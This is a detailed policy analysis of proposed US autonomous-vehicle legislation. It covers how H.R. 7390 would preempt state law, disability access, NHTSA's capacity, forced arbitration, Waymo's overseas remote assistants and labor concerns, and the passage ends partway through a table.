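In September, a House Democrat urged NHTSA to act against the misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). A broader vehicle safety bill addresses the issue through consumer information. Its May 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), has sections on information about partially automated cars and would create a working group to help the public understand how these cars differ from AVs. Consumer Reports welcomed the bill's measures against misleading claims about automation.

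Better information should help buyers who believe their car can drive itself, but it will do less for drivers who know the rules and fall asleep anyway. A safety case may not be the best remedy for those drivers either, because the main problem at Level 2 is keeping a person attentive. Congress could address that problem directly, without changing the scope of H.R. 7390, by requiring driver monitoring that meets a performance standard.

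### Access for people with disabilities

Peña and Farrah presented AVs as a way for people who can't drive to travel independently. According to Farrah, 25.5 million Americans have disabilities that limit their travel, and about 560,000 never leave home because of transportation difficulties. Several disability organizations, including the National Federation of the Blind and the United Spinal Association, have joined the industry's campaign for a federal framework.

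The AV Accessibility Act would forbid states to issue driver's licenses in a way that prevents people with disabilities, or anyone else without a license, from riding in an AV as a passenger. A state could exclude these passengers by requiring someone in the vehicle to hold a license even when the software does all the driving. The act would also order a study of how streets and pickup areas could help people with disabilities find and board AVs.

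The act, as Farrah described it, does not require the vehicles to be accessible. A wheelchair user could have a legal right to ride in a robotaxi but be unable to get into it. Waymo's testimony describes screen-reader support, audio cues and custom honks that help blind passengers find their car, but no wheelchair-accessible vehicle. Tesla's testimony mentions screen readers and room for service animals, but doesn't cover wheelchairs.

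Consumer Reports asked Congress to require accessible design, including physical accommodations, because it did not expect the market to provide this on its own. The National Consumers League warned against weakening enforcement of the Americans with Disabilities Act or overriding state accessibility laws. H.R. 7390 lists accessibility among its purposes but does not require it.

Farrah proposed federal money to test a standard attachment that lets wheelchair users secure their chairs automatically. The May version of H.R. 7389 has a section on such systems. They are important because a robotaxi has no driver to fasten the straps, but passengers would still need a vehicle with a ramp or lift and enough room inside.

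## Preemption: which state powers a federal law would remove

H.R. 7390 would not require robotaxis to carry wheelchair users, so a state legislature might require it. The bill's preemption clause would determine whether that state law could stand. The clause also bears on sales bans, driver requirements, crash reports and lawsuits, and its effect on several of them is hard to predict.

### Express and implied preemption

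Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a state or local law that conflicts with it. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute what the states may not do, and implied when a court infers the limit from the rest of federal law. In written answers to senators after the hearing, Smith described three grounds for inferring it: Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room, a company cannot obey both laws, or a company could obey both but the state law would frustrate the federal law's purpose. Cases on the third ground are especially hard to predict because judges must first decide what the federal purpose was.

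Congress can protect state law with a savings clause, which lists the laws or lawsuits that a federal statute leaves in force. A federal rule can also let states set only stricter requirements (a floor) or only looser ones (a ceiling). Suppose NHTSA required driverless cars to stop within 100 feet in a certain test. A state could require them to stop within 80 feet if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

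Under the 1966 Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a state safety standard must be identical to any federal standard for the same aspect of performance. *Relationship to other laws*, the section of the U.S. Code that sets this rule, makes an exception for governments, which may set a higher standard for vehicles they buy for their own use. It also says that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law under which injured people often sue. Juries can therefore usually treat the federal standard as a minimum. For example, a jury can find a car defective because it lacked antilock brakes, even if its brakes met the federal standard and the state could not set a stricter one.

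### Two lawsuits over airbags and seat belts

In 1992, Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia law, arguing that the company had been negligent not to install one. Honda had complied with the federal standard, which required some 1987 cars to have passive restraints, devices that protect people without their having to do anything. Manufacturers could choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other passive restraints.

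The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda in 2000. Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, found that the act's express preemption clause did not bar the suit, because the savings clause implies that some common-law claims survive. But he also found that the savings clause did not rule out implied preemption, and that a verdict for Geier would have obstructed a federal purpose. The Department of Transportation had wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually, starting with 10% of 1987 cars. It hoped to learn which worked best, give manufacturers time to solve safety and cost problems, and avoid a backlash like the one in the 1970s against cars that would not start until the occupants buckled up. A legal duty to put an airbag in every car like Geier's would have undone that plan.

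Eleven years later, the court reached the opposite result in a similar case. In 2002, another vehicle hit the Williamson family's Mazda minivan head-on. Thanh Williamson, who was in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. Two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let Mazda install either kind of belt in her seat, and the California courts dismissed the family's suit because of the Geier ruling.

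In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that dismissal without dissent. Breyer, again writing for the court, found that the department had left Mazda the choice mainly because it thought requiring shoulder belts in those seats would not be worth the cost. The department believed shoulder belts were safer and was not seeking a mix of belt types. The standard was therefore only a minimum, and a jury could hold Mazda to a higher one. Breyer noted that many federal standards reflect a judgment about cost, and that if this alone blocked lawsuits, an agency could not make such a standard a mere minimum.

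Honda and Mazda both obeyed a standard that gave them a choice. The cases came out differently because regulators offered the choice for different reasons, and in both the justices gave weight to the federal government's explanation. A manufacturer therefore can't be sure how a new federal rule will affect lawsuits, and the administration in office when a case reaches court may influence the outcome. An administration that reversed an earlier position would probably have less influence, since the court noted in Williamson that the department had not contradicted itself.

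### The clause in H.R. 7390

The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a paragraph to the preemption section of the 1966 act. The paragraph would bar states, cities and counties from using any rule with the force of law to prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from selling or importing an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one. The same protection would cover making these products for sale and "introducing" them into interstate commerce. It would apply if the manufacturer "develops a safety case".

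Lawyers could dispute how far that sentence reaches. "In part" extends it beyond outright bans, perhaps to permits and other conditions that keep some vehicles out. But its verbs concern bringing a product to market and do not include "operate." Sidley, analyzing the January draft, which had the same wording here, thought states might keep their authority over vehicles already in use, such as the power to revoke an operating license. A robotaxi company could reply that it never sells its cars and only uses them to carry passengers, so a state that forbids it to operate keeps its product out of commerce altogether.

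The safety case condition is easy to meet because nobody has to approve the document. The bill also gives state agencies no access to it, so a state that suspected a safety case was too weak to qualify for the protection would have trouble proving it.

The clause would also stop states from requiring manufacturers to report information about a "covered crash", the bill's term for the serious crashes that companies would report to the national repository.

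The clause has two exceptions. A state could enforce a law identical to the bill's own requirements on safety cases and the repository, so it could act against a company that had no safety case, but it could not require more than the bill does. Under the clause's own savings provision, complying with those requirements would not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

The clause then lists the areas in which states and cities would keep their authority:

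- traffic laws
- vehicle registration
- safety and emissions inspections
- congestion management
- insurance
- generally applicable consumer protection laws
- environmental laws.

Driver licensing is not on the list. Neither are taxi and ride-hailing permits, disability access or emergency response.

A final provision preserves state laws on the sale, distribution, repair or service of these vehicles by dealers, manufacturers and distributors. Smith asked how Congress could preserve state sales laws in the same paragraph that stops states from prohibiting sales. The provision is probably meant to protect the franchise laws that many states use to control who may sell cars. A court would probably read it that way, because a broader reading would undo the paragraph's restriction on states.

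The list of preserved powers limits only the new paragraph. The older rule that state vehicle standards must match federal ones would still apply. Once NHTSA issued the safety case standard that H.R. 7390 calls for, a manufacturer could challenge California's own safety case requirement because it was not identical to the federal one. California could answer that the 1966 act preempts only state standards that regulate an "aspect of performance", and that a rule about documents does not.

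### How seven state rules would fare

No court has interpreted the clause, so the results in this table are predictions. They assume that the manufacturer has a safety case.

| State or local rule | Likely result | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling robotaxis | Fails | The clause directly forbids bans on sales |
| Required human aboard | Unclear | Whether the rule is a traffic law or a partial ban |
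| Cap on fleet size | Survives if it manages congestion; otherwise unclear | The state's reason for the cap |
| Backup control for firefighters | Probably fails | The rule sets a condition on the vehicle's design |
| Wheelchair access | Unclear | Whether the rule applies to each vehicle or to the service |
| State crash reports | Fail for serious crashes; survive for other events | The definition of a covered crash |
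| Jury verdict that a design was unsafe | Usually survives | Whether the verdict would obstruct a federal purpose |

A federal law would most clearly preempt a state ban on sales, but such a ban would matter little to a company like Waymo, which runs its own fleet. It is less clear whether the law would preempt a ban on robotaxi service. Smith asked whether a state would have any authority over a manufacturer that operates its own robotaxis, since even ordinary ride-hailing rules could count as a partial prohibition. If they did, a state could regulate a ride-hailing company with human drivers but not one that builds its own driverless cars. A robotaxi company that bought its cars and software from others might not count as a manufacturer, and would then have a weaker claim to protection from state rules.

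#### A required human aboard

New York could defend its licensed-driver requirement as a traffic law. Smith pointed out that the exception for traffic laws seems to let a state require an attentive human to supervise every vehicle on its roads, which would defeat much of the bill's purpose. A company would argue that requiring a driver partly prohibits its cars, because driverless operation is what it sells.

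Both readings are reasonable, but the industry's requests suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the broader one. Farrah asked Congress to specify that Level 4 and 5 trucks in interstate commerce are "expressly allowed to operate without a human driver on board". H.R. 7390 contains no provision that direct for trucks or cars.

A state might instead require the driving system to hold its own license, as a human driver must. This would be less restrictive than requiring a human in every car, but it could be easier to challenge, because licensing is not among the powers the clause preserves. California's deployment permit would face a similar challenge.

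#### Fleet caps

The clause preserves authority over "congestion management", so a city could probably limit the number of robotaxis downtown at rush hour. A cap of ten robotaxis for a whole state would look more like a ban. A robotaxi company would argue that congestion was a pretext, and a court would have to decide whether the state's reason mattered. California's power to shrink a company's fleet after a safety problem is unrelated to congestion, so whether the state kept it would depend on whether the clause covers vehicles already in service.

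#### Controls for firefighters

Smith wants first responders to be able to move a disabled AV themselves, with safeguards against misuse. Calling the company's remote assistants may not work, because firefighters often wear gloves too bulky for a phone, and noise at the scene can drown out a voice from the car's speakers. Firefighters also may not have time to look up each manufacturer's instructions, as NHTSA's database holds 636 emergency response guides for electric vehicles alone.

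A court would probably treat a state requirement for a simple backup control as a partial prohibition on selling vehicles without one, because it sets a condition on the vehicle's design. Smith was not entirely sure, writing in one place that the bill "would" prohibit such a requirement and in a footnote that it "could". A state might try to impose the requirement through registration or safety inspections, which the clause preserves. A city could also require the control in AVs it buys for its own fire department.

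NHTSA might be unable to require a control for firefighters, because H.R. 7390 would stop it from requiring controls intended only for a human driver. The agency could argue that this control has a different purpose. If that argument failed too, nobody could require the control without another act of Congress. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill for national standards to keep AVs from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

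#### Wheelchair access

Smith told Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, that he was "very concerned" about the effect of preemption on state accessibility laws, even if Congress didn't intend one. A company could challenge a state law requiring a ramp in every robotaxi as a partial prohibition, because the law would determine which vehicles manufacturers could put on the state's roads. A rule about service would have a better chance of surviving. For example, it might require a company to offer wheelchair users the same waiting times as other passengers but let it decide how many accessible vehicles to buy. However, Smith said such fleet-wide rules have rarely given people with disabilities anything close to equivalent service in conventional transportation.

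A fee should be even safer from preemption. California collects five cents on every Uber and Lyft trip to support transportation for people with disabilities, and extending that charge to robotaxis would not prohibit anything.

#### Crash reports

California could no longer require manufacturers to report fatal crashes to the state, but it could still require reports of minor collisions, stalled cars and cars that illegally pass school buses. State officials would have to rely on the federal repository for information on serious crashes, and companies could take 30 days or more to report to it. Police could presumably still investigate at the scene under state traffic law.

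Under this arrangement, if Congress widened the definition of a covered crash to include every crash with a police report, NHTSA would get more data, but states would lose the power to require their own reports on those crashes too.

#### Jury verdicts

Suppose a driverless car kills a pedestrian at night, and the family argues that the manufacturer should have fitted lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, instead of relying on cameras. The savings provisions would protect this suit from express preemption. The manufacturer could still cite Geier and argue that Congress left the choice of sensors open so that companies would try different designs. It could also note that the bill's stated purposes include "encouraging the testing and deployment" of these vehicles. The family would cite Williamson and answer that a safety case is only a minimum. The family has the better argument,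 because H.R. 7390 contains no plan for a mix of sensors like the department's plan for airbags. But NHTSA could strengthen the manufacturer's position by saying in a later rule that it wanted such a mix.

A suit over missing manual controls would be riskier for the plaintiff. If a passenger claimed that a robotaxi should have had a brake pedal, the company could point out that Congress had deliberately allowed cars without one. The bill's savings provision mentions the requirements for safety cases and crash data, but not the section on manual controls. Smith asked whether naming only some provisions implied that compliance with the others could shield a company from liability. He also noted that one of the named provisions applies only to the Department of Transportation, so no company could comply with it.

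### The case for one national rule

Congress accepted part of the argument for preemption in 1966. According to Breyer's opinion in Geier, it wanted to avoid the conflict, cost and occasional danger that too many different safety standards could create. A factory that builds cars for the whole country can't easily fit a different recorder or emergency control for each state. In testimony, Farrah applies the same principle to AVs, treating vehicle design, construction and performance as solely federal matters.

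Supporters also expect certainty to encourage investment. *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that Honda praised the House bill for seeking "a single national standard", and that Tesla said it would "unlock significant growth in U.S. manufacturing". A company considering a factory for cars without steering wheels needs to know that it can use or sell them in enough states to pay for the factory. A state law restricting these cars that might pass in five years is a risk, even if no state has such a law today.

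This reasoning applies better to hardware than to driving. Software can follow different rules in different states, and it has to, because traffic laws differ and H.R. 7390 would require systems to be able to obey them. States have also written few conflicting design requirements. Smith therefore called legislation to "preemptively preempt" the states "a problem in search of a problem". Advocates of preemption can reasonably answer that it is easier to agree on one design rule before dozens of legislatures have written their own.

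### Smith's objections and the answers to them

Smith doubts that preemption would create certainty. In his testimony, he predicted years of litigation over what states could still do and therefore what companies could do. The history of the 1966 act supports him. Its preemption provisions are much shorter than the clause in H.R. 7390, yet the Supreme Court did not decide Geier until 34 years after the act passed. By then, courts in at least five states had allowed suits like Geier's, while every federal appeals court to consider the question had blocked them. The Williamson family waited nearly nine years after their crash for a decision that only allowed their case to proceed.

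Bob Latta, the bill's sponsor, has described his approach as "nimble and narrowly targeted", according to Smart Cities Dive. Congress could answer many of the dozen questions that Smith put to the senators by drafting the bill more clearly. For example, it could specify whether "introducing" a vehicle includes operating it, and correct the savings provision. But members would then have to decide openly whether to override New York's driver requirement, which could lose the bill votes. Concern about preemption had already contributed to a narrow 12–11 House committee vote in February.

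Smith's second objection is that states could lose the power to order unsafe vehicles off the road. Advocates can point to the exceptions for registration, inspections and traffic law. Farrah also stressed that NHTSA would keep its powers to investigate defects and failures to meet federal standards.

That answer depends on whether a state could refuse to register an entire model because it considered the software unsafe, which the clause leaves open. If it could, states would keep the power that Smith cares about, but a state opposed to AVs could also use registration to keep them out. If it couldn't, a state could act against one car with worn brakes but not against a thousand cars with the same dangerous software. The problem would grow as vehicles aged. Smith asked whether a state could make a company update its safety case after one year or ten, and the bill provides no clear answer.

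On competition abroad, Latta argued that a federal framework would give the United States "an opportunity to set the global standard for AV safety". Smith replied that American federalism has nothing to do with the country's credibility problem overseas. Even if other governments wanted an American model, they could copy the safety case requirement without copying the rules about what Texas or California may do. Latta's argument therefore supports federal safety standards more than it supports preemption.

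Smith's last objection is about consent. He would "absolutely not" advise a community to ban AVs, but he thinks keeping that option makes it easier to persuade people to accept them. Local governments also do unpaid work for AV companies. They share maps of schools and information about special events, and their first responders wake passengers who have fallen asleep in robotaxis. A city with no say over the service would have less reason to help and less bargaining power when it wanted something in return.

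Farrah's association says companies should engage with communities before they begin operating, but this principle is voluntary. A stronger answer is that a local ban also harms people who never wanted it, such as a blind resident who would have used the service. Some states, including Texas, have already taken the power to impose such bans from their cities, so federal preemption would take little more from Austin.

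Smith expects that if Congress equipped federal regulators to do the job well, many states would "happily defer" and others would fill the gaps. This would probably work where officials worry mainly about safety. It would do less in states where unions oppose driverless vehicles because of jobs, which include some of the states that companies most want Congress to open.

### A shared responsibility

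In presenting the industry's request, Farrah described regulation as a responsibility shared by federal and state governments, "working together" but each within its own area. Cantwell took this as a concession. While questioning Smith, she said Farrah had "just said he doesn't believe in preempting states" and called that a good thing.

Farrah's written requests are not easy to reconcile with her summary. He welcomed the inclusion of many of his association's priorities in the draft SELF DRIVE Act. His request on driverless trucks would override any state requirement for a human aboard, and the AV Accessibility Act, which he supported, would restrict how states issue driver's licenses. His position is consistent if "preempting states" means taking over matters that belong to them, because he considers vehicle design already a federal matter. But whether someone must be in the vehicle concerns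 its operation, which states have long regulated for passenger cars.

H.R. 7390 doesn't follow Farrah's division between federal and state powers either. Its clause covers prohibitions on sale and introduction into commerce. That could include taxi permits, while its effect on some design rules would depend on the argument over registration and inspections. The 2017 House bill, which targeted state rules on design, construction and performance, would fit his description better, though even that distinction is less clear when software does the driving.

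Cantwell noted that the Teamsters, safety advocates and even insurers had criticized the unclear preemption language in the House. Two insurance trade associations also sent the Senate committee statements saying that safety and state involvement should be central to regulating autonomous vehicles (Insurance Journal, *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades*, 2026). Cantwell left open the possibility of preemption but said it would require "a real law" with "real teeth".

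## Oversight, liability and labor: the conditions that critics set

Most critics at the hearing, like Cantwell, would accept a federal law on certain conditions. The AFL-CIO's federation of transportation unions took the same position, and its president, Greg Regan (2026), called the existing mix of state and local rules "simply untenable" in *Statement for the Record* and asked Congress for a national framework. But the Teamsters in California, according to Cantwell, called for a ban on Waymo during the House debate. The other critics mainly wanted a regulator that could enforce the rules, access to the courts for injured people, controls on remote staff, and worker protections.

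### NHTSA's staff and workload

Cantwell said the Trump administration had "tried to gut" NHTSA. According to her figures, the agency had lost 25% of its employees and launched 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024, and its Office of Automation had only four people at one point in 2025.

The first figure is accurate, and if anything a little low. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) gave the same proportion, citing data Congress received on employees taking financial incentives to leave. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) says NHTSA reportedly had 554 active employees by January 2026, down 30% from a peak of 790 in 2024. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) still used the January number in late August, so it is unclear whether the agency has grown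 or shrunk since January.

Cantwell gave no source for her other two figures. Smith also indicated that the automation office was very small, telling senators that workers at a single McDonald's would easily outnumber the team. The law firm Foley & Lardner described NHTSA's enforcement as aggressive and counted more than 30 investigations that the agency had opened or upgraded since January 2025. This count doesn't contradict Cantwell, because it includes upgrades of older cases and the firm didn't compare it with 2024.

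The administration disputed that the cuts had harmed safety. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said his department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Claims Journal (2025). After an early round of layoffs, NHTSA said its workforce was still 30% larger than under previous administrations, CBT News reported. More people left after that, and by January 2026 the agency had about 18% fewer employees than the roughly 675 it reportedly had in 2023.

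Congress is partly responsible for the agency's resources. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $1.6 billion for NHTSA, 6.8% less than the year before, and Congress appropriated $23 million less than the request.

More staff would not fully solve the problem, because NHTSA was slow even when it was larger. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered it to write 22 rules. By 2022 it had finished six, all late. In December 2024, before the cuts, it still had 19 rules to complete from the last three highway acts. Given that record, the deadlines in H.R. 7390 look optimistic.

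On the industry side, Moravy wanted a federal framework that would equip NHTSA to handle AVs, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Requiring safety cases would make companies assemble the safety evidence themselves, but NHTSA would still need people able to find mistakes in it. Smith suggested hiring "hackers in the broad and best sense", who can take a system apart and question its assumptions.

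### The company as driver

After an ordinary crash, an injured person can sue the driver for carelessness. If no human was driving, the victim may instead have to show that the vehicle was defective, which can require costly expert analysis of its software.

Treating the company as the driver, as Smith does, would simplify such a case. He says a company drives through its "machine agents", the hardware and software, and its "human agents", including remote assistants. If a robotaxi ran a red light, the victim could argue that the company drove carelessly, without first working out whether the software or an employee made the mistake.

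Moravy and Peña accepted part of this. When Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, raised concerns about arbitration, both said their companies would take legal responsibility for harm caused by a hardware or software failure. Smith's principle would also cover bad advice from a remote assistant or a manager's decision to keep cars running in a dangerous storm. The assurances to Moreno also don't change the contract that passengers accept.

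### Riders, pedestrians and arbitration

Cantwell said Waymo's terms of service require riders to take disputes to binding arbitration instead of court. When she asked Peña about this, he said it was outside his expertise and offered to get back to her. Smith told her such terms were "unfortunately" common in the industry. Cantwell said she would not allow companies to apply a practice from games and apps to cars.

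If a Waymo robotaxi runs a red light and injures its passenger and a pedestrian, the pedestrian, who has not agreed to Waymo's terms of service, can sue in open court. The passenger accepted those terms to book the ride, so Waymo could insist on arbitration, even if the two have identical injuries. It is less clear whether a friend who rode along without an account would have to arbitrate.

Arbitration is often secret, so other victims and regulators may not learn what went wrong. Smith illustrated the value of a public trial with a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver-assistance system went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. He said the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers bound to arbitrate. For years Tesla insisted that it did not have key data about the crash. It acknowledged having the data on its servers only after an independent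 expert recovered it from the vehicle. A jury awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and a judge upheld the full award in February 2026.

That case involved a Level 2 system with a human driver, so it doesn't establish who is liable for a robotaxi crash. The right to sue also doesn't always make the facts public. Cruise settled with the pedestrian its car had dragged, and the public never learned the terms.

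Smith would accept arbitration that was voluntary, transparent and open to review, but he called forced arbitration a betrayal of public trust. Companies usually defend arbitration as faster and cheaper than going to court, which may be true of a dispute over a fare. Smith thought forced arbitration was especially unfair to people with disabilities. A blind person who dislikes a company's terms can't choose to drive instead. Arbitration clauses also often bar class actions, which makes it harder to prove a pattern of discrimination. In one survey he cited, 60% of blind and low-vision people who mainly used ride-hailing reported discrimination.

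The Supreme Court has interpreted the Federal Arbitration Act to override state laws against class-action waivers, and Smith told senators that states have no real power to protect their residents from forced arbitration. H.R. 7390 would preserve common-law liability, but a rider with a valid claim might still have to take it to an arbitrator. Congress would therefore have to act to meet Cantwell's condition. It made a similar exception in 2022, when it gave victims of sexual assault and harassment the right to go to court despite an arbitration agreement. That law passed the House 335 to 97.

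### Whether lawyers and insurers are protecting their income

Some AV supporters suspect that talk of accountability hides a financial motive. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) argued that the biggest obstacle to safer cars was the industry that profits when people get hurt. Cruz had made a similar charge against insurers at the hearing.

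Both groups do have money at stake. The trial lawyers' association opposed even the 2018 Senate draft that tried to address its concerns about liability and arbitration. This supports the suspicion that some opponents would reject almost any bill.

But injured passengers have an interest in being able to go to court, whether or not their lawyers profit, and Waymo has an interest in preventing it. The insurers' own research institute found in Waymo's favor. The motives of lawyers and insurers are a good reason to check their claims, but Congress still has to decide who should pay when a robotaxi injures someone.

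### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

Senator Markey asked about remote assistants at the hearing. Peña confirmed that some of Waymo's assistants worked in the Philippines but could not say how many, according to Carscoops. "They do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said. Markey called the use of overseas staff "completely unacceptable" and complained that Waymo was replacing taxi drivers and then sending the remaining human jobs abroad, The Blaze reported.

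Markey had written to Waymo and six other companies the day before. Their answers show that "remote assistance" can mean advising a vehicle or, in some cases, moving it. The truck developer Aurora allows only advice. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a specialist might help a truck interpret an unusual road closure, but the truck's system decides whether it can safely follow the suggestion. As a last resort, Tesla's employees can take direct control to move a car out of a bad position, starting at no more than 2 mph and going up to 10 mph.

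In its February 17 reply to Markey, Waymo described a service close to Aurora's. The car sends a question when it meets an ambiguous situation, keeps driving itself while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff in the United States prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph. The company said it had never used the tool outside training.

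| Company | Where its assistants work | Remote movement of the vehicle | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | None | No figure given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | None | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Direct control up to 10 mph | No figure given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 2 mph prompt, for US staff only | 150 milliseconds from US centers, 250 from abroad |
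| Zoox | United States | None | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Waymo also supplied the numbers that Peña had lacked. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and roughly half of its assistants were in the Philippines. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, even if they were never idle, so they can't be driving the cars for most of each trip. The low ratio of assistants to cars also helps explain the overload during the San Francisco blackout.

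All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo said the figure was a trade secret and that the rate per mile was falling. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much each system depends on people or whether that dependence is declining.

#### Licenses and delay

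Waymo's assistants in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driver's license, have a clean driving record and speak English well. Waymo trains them on local American road rules and retrains them every six months. Markey's office objected that a foreign license is no substitute for a US driving exam. It found no other company in which a large share of the assistants lacked a US license. The concern is reasonable when an assistant has to interpret a traffic rule, but much less so when the assistant is checking whether a passenger left the car dirty.

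Markey also worried that distance would delay communications and leave assistants looking at an outdated picture. Waymo's signals take a tenth of a second longer each way when the assistant is abroad. In that time, a car at 30 mph covers about four feet. But Waymo said an assistant's answer takes "a matter of seconds" in total, and in three seconds the same car would travel 132 feet. Most of the delay therefore comes from the assistant looking at the scene and choosing an answer, wherever the assistant is.

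Delay is more dangerous when remote staff steer a car than when they only give it advice. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving hazardous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. By this reasoning, Tesla's missing delay figure matters most because its staff can control a car directly, although Tesla's low speed limit reduces that risk.

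#### Bad advice

Every company said its vehicles would ignore unsafe suggestions. Markey's office found a counterexample in a National Transportation Safety Board investigation: a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. The case shows that a car can fully control its own steering and still break the law because a person gave it wrong information. It isn't evidence against overseas staff in particular, because Markey's office did not establish where the assistant was or what license the assistant held.

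For this reason, Phil Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. Under Smith's approach to liability, an injured person would not need to establish whether the assistants are drivers, because the company is responsible for both its assistants and its software.

#### Security and proposed rules

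Markey also warned of "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. Waymo answered that it encrypts communications, limits each assistant to tasks they are certified for, and bans personal devices from the operations floor. It also said TÜV SÜD had audited the program, including its cybersecurity, in 2025. Because assistants can't steer, an intruder who took over one of their accounts should have less power than one who hacked a remote-driving system. But the school bus incident suggests that false information alone could still cause harm.

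The concern was bipartisan. Carter, a House Republican from Georgia, wrote to the Transportation Department in *Urging Sec. Duffy to Investigate Foreign Based Remote Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). On March 31, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's practices. A California bill would have set requirements for remote assistants, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Smith told the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee that local officials want the assistants to work in the same state as the cars, a much stricter demand than keeping them in the country.

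### The unions and heavy trucks

The transportation unions wanted Congress to set minimum safety standards before companies deploy AVs, and to fund the agencies that would enforce them. Regan also asked for a trained operator on every automated vehicle used for public transit. He argued that a bus operator can respond to violence, medical emergencies and software failures. Any transit agency that bought automated vehicles with federal money would have to submit a plan for training its workforce, as agencies already do for certain low-emission bus grants.

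The case for an operator is stronger on a crowded bus than in a taxi carrying one person, because bus passengers may need help with each other. But requiring one would also remove much of the financial reason to automate buses, since the transit agency would still pay someone to be aboard.

The Teamsters were most worried about heavy trucks. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), the January House draft, if enacted, would have been the first federal statute to advance AV regulations for trucking and would have helped autonomous freight move beyond a perpetual "testing" phase. Unions had also helped stall bills in several state legislatures, and those efforts would matter little if Congress preempted state law and opened every state's highways at once.

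Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked what the industry would say to truck drivers. Farrah replied that anyone driving a truck today would be able to retire as a truck driver, and that he expected human-driven and automated trucks to work in a combined network. His assurance about retirement could prove true if automation spreads slowly, but he was also asking Congress to help it spread faster. The assurance also didn't cover people hoping to become truck drivers. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote specialists. This shows that drivers can move into the new jobs, but not how many of those jobs there will be.

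Ride-hailing drivers have begun to raise similar complaints. In August 2026, a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta said Waymo was pushing down their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). More competition for passengers could lower pay, but so could a change in how the apps pay drivers. At the hearing, Moreno had pointed out that Waymo charged riders about as much as Uber did without having to pay a driver.

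A September proposal in Minneapolis would require a human behind the wheel of Waymo's cars. Safety was part of the reason, but protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger one, according to *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026). Even a strong safety case can't address the concern about jobs.

Smith admitted he had no good answers on jobs. He noted the AV industry had so far created far more jobs than it had eliminated, but expected any large transition to be painful for the people it displaced. He wanted the government to set up an early-warning system for job losses, drawing on unions, employers and state agencies.

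### Privacy and disability access

The cameras that robotaxis use to see the road also film people who have never used the service. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked how companies would protect the data. Peña said Waymo does not share information that identifies riders without a valid legal order, and Moravy said Tesla's data collection is opt-in and aggregated. When asked whether Google would use ride data to target Waymo's customers, Peña said there was no plan to.

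Smith objected that these are company policies, which a company can change. He wanted the law to specify when the government may obtain such data, because companies can give officials information that would otherwise require a warrant. Consent is also of little use to pedestrians, who have no account in which to opt out.

Senator Duckworth welcomed the technology's potential to improve disability access but noted that Tesla does not sell a factory-built wheelchair-accessible model. Peña said Waymo offers wheelchair-accessible rides, but not in fully autonomous vehicles. The company was looking for a manufacturer to supply a universal system for securing wheelchairs, and he could not say when it would be ready.

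Smith suggested that Congress require safety cases to cover passengers with disabilities and that it give priority to accessible designs when companies seek exemptions from vehicle standards. He also proposed raising the federal fuel tax by a cent a gallon to pay for accessible transportation, so that the cost would not fall on robotaxi passengers alone.

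## What federal regulators can do without a new law

In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Farrah warned that Congress could "maintain a void at the federal level" by doing nothing. He also asked for policies to supplement the Department of Transportation's "broad authority to regulate vehicles on public roads". The second description reflects the law more accurately. NHTSA has few rules for automated driving, but it can already write many of the rules the industry wants.

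| Tool | What NHTSA can already do | What would need a statute |
|---|---|---|
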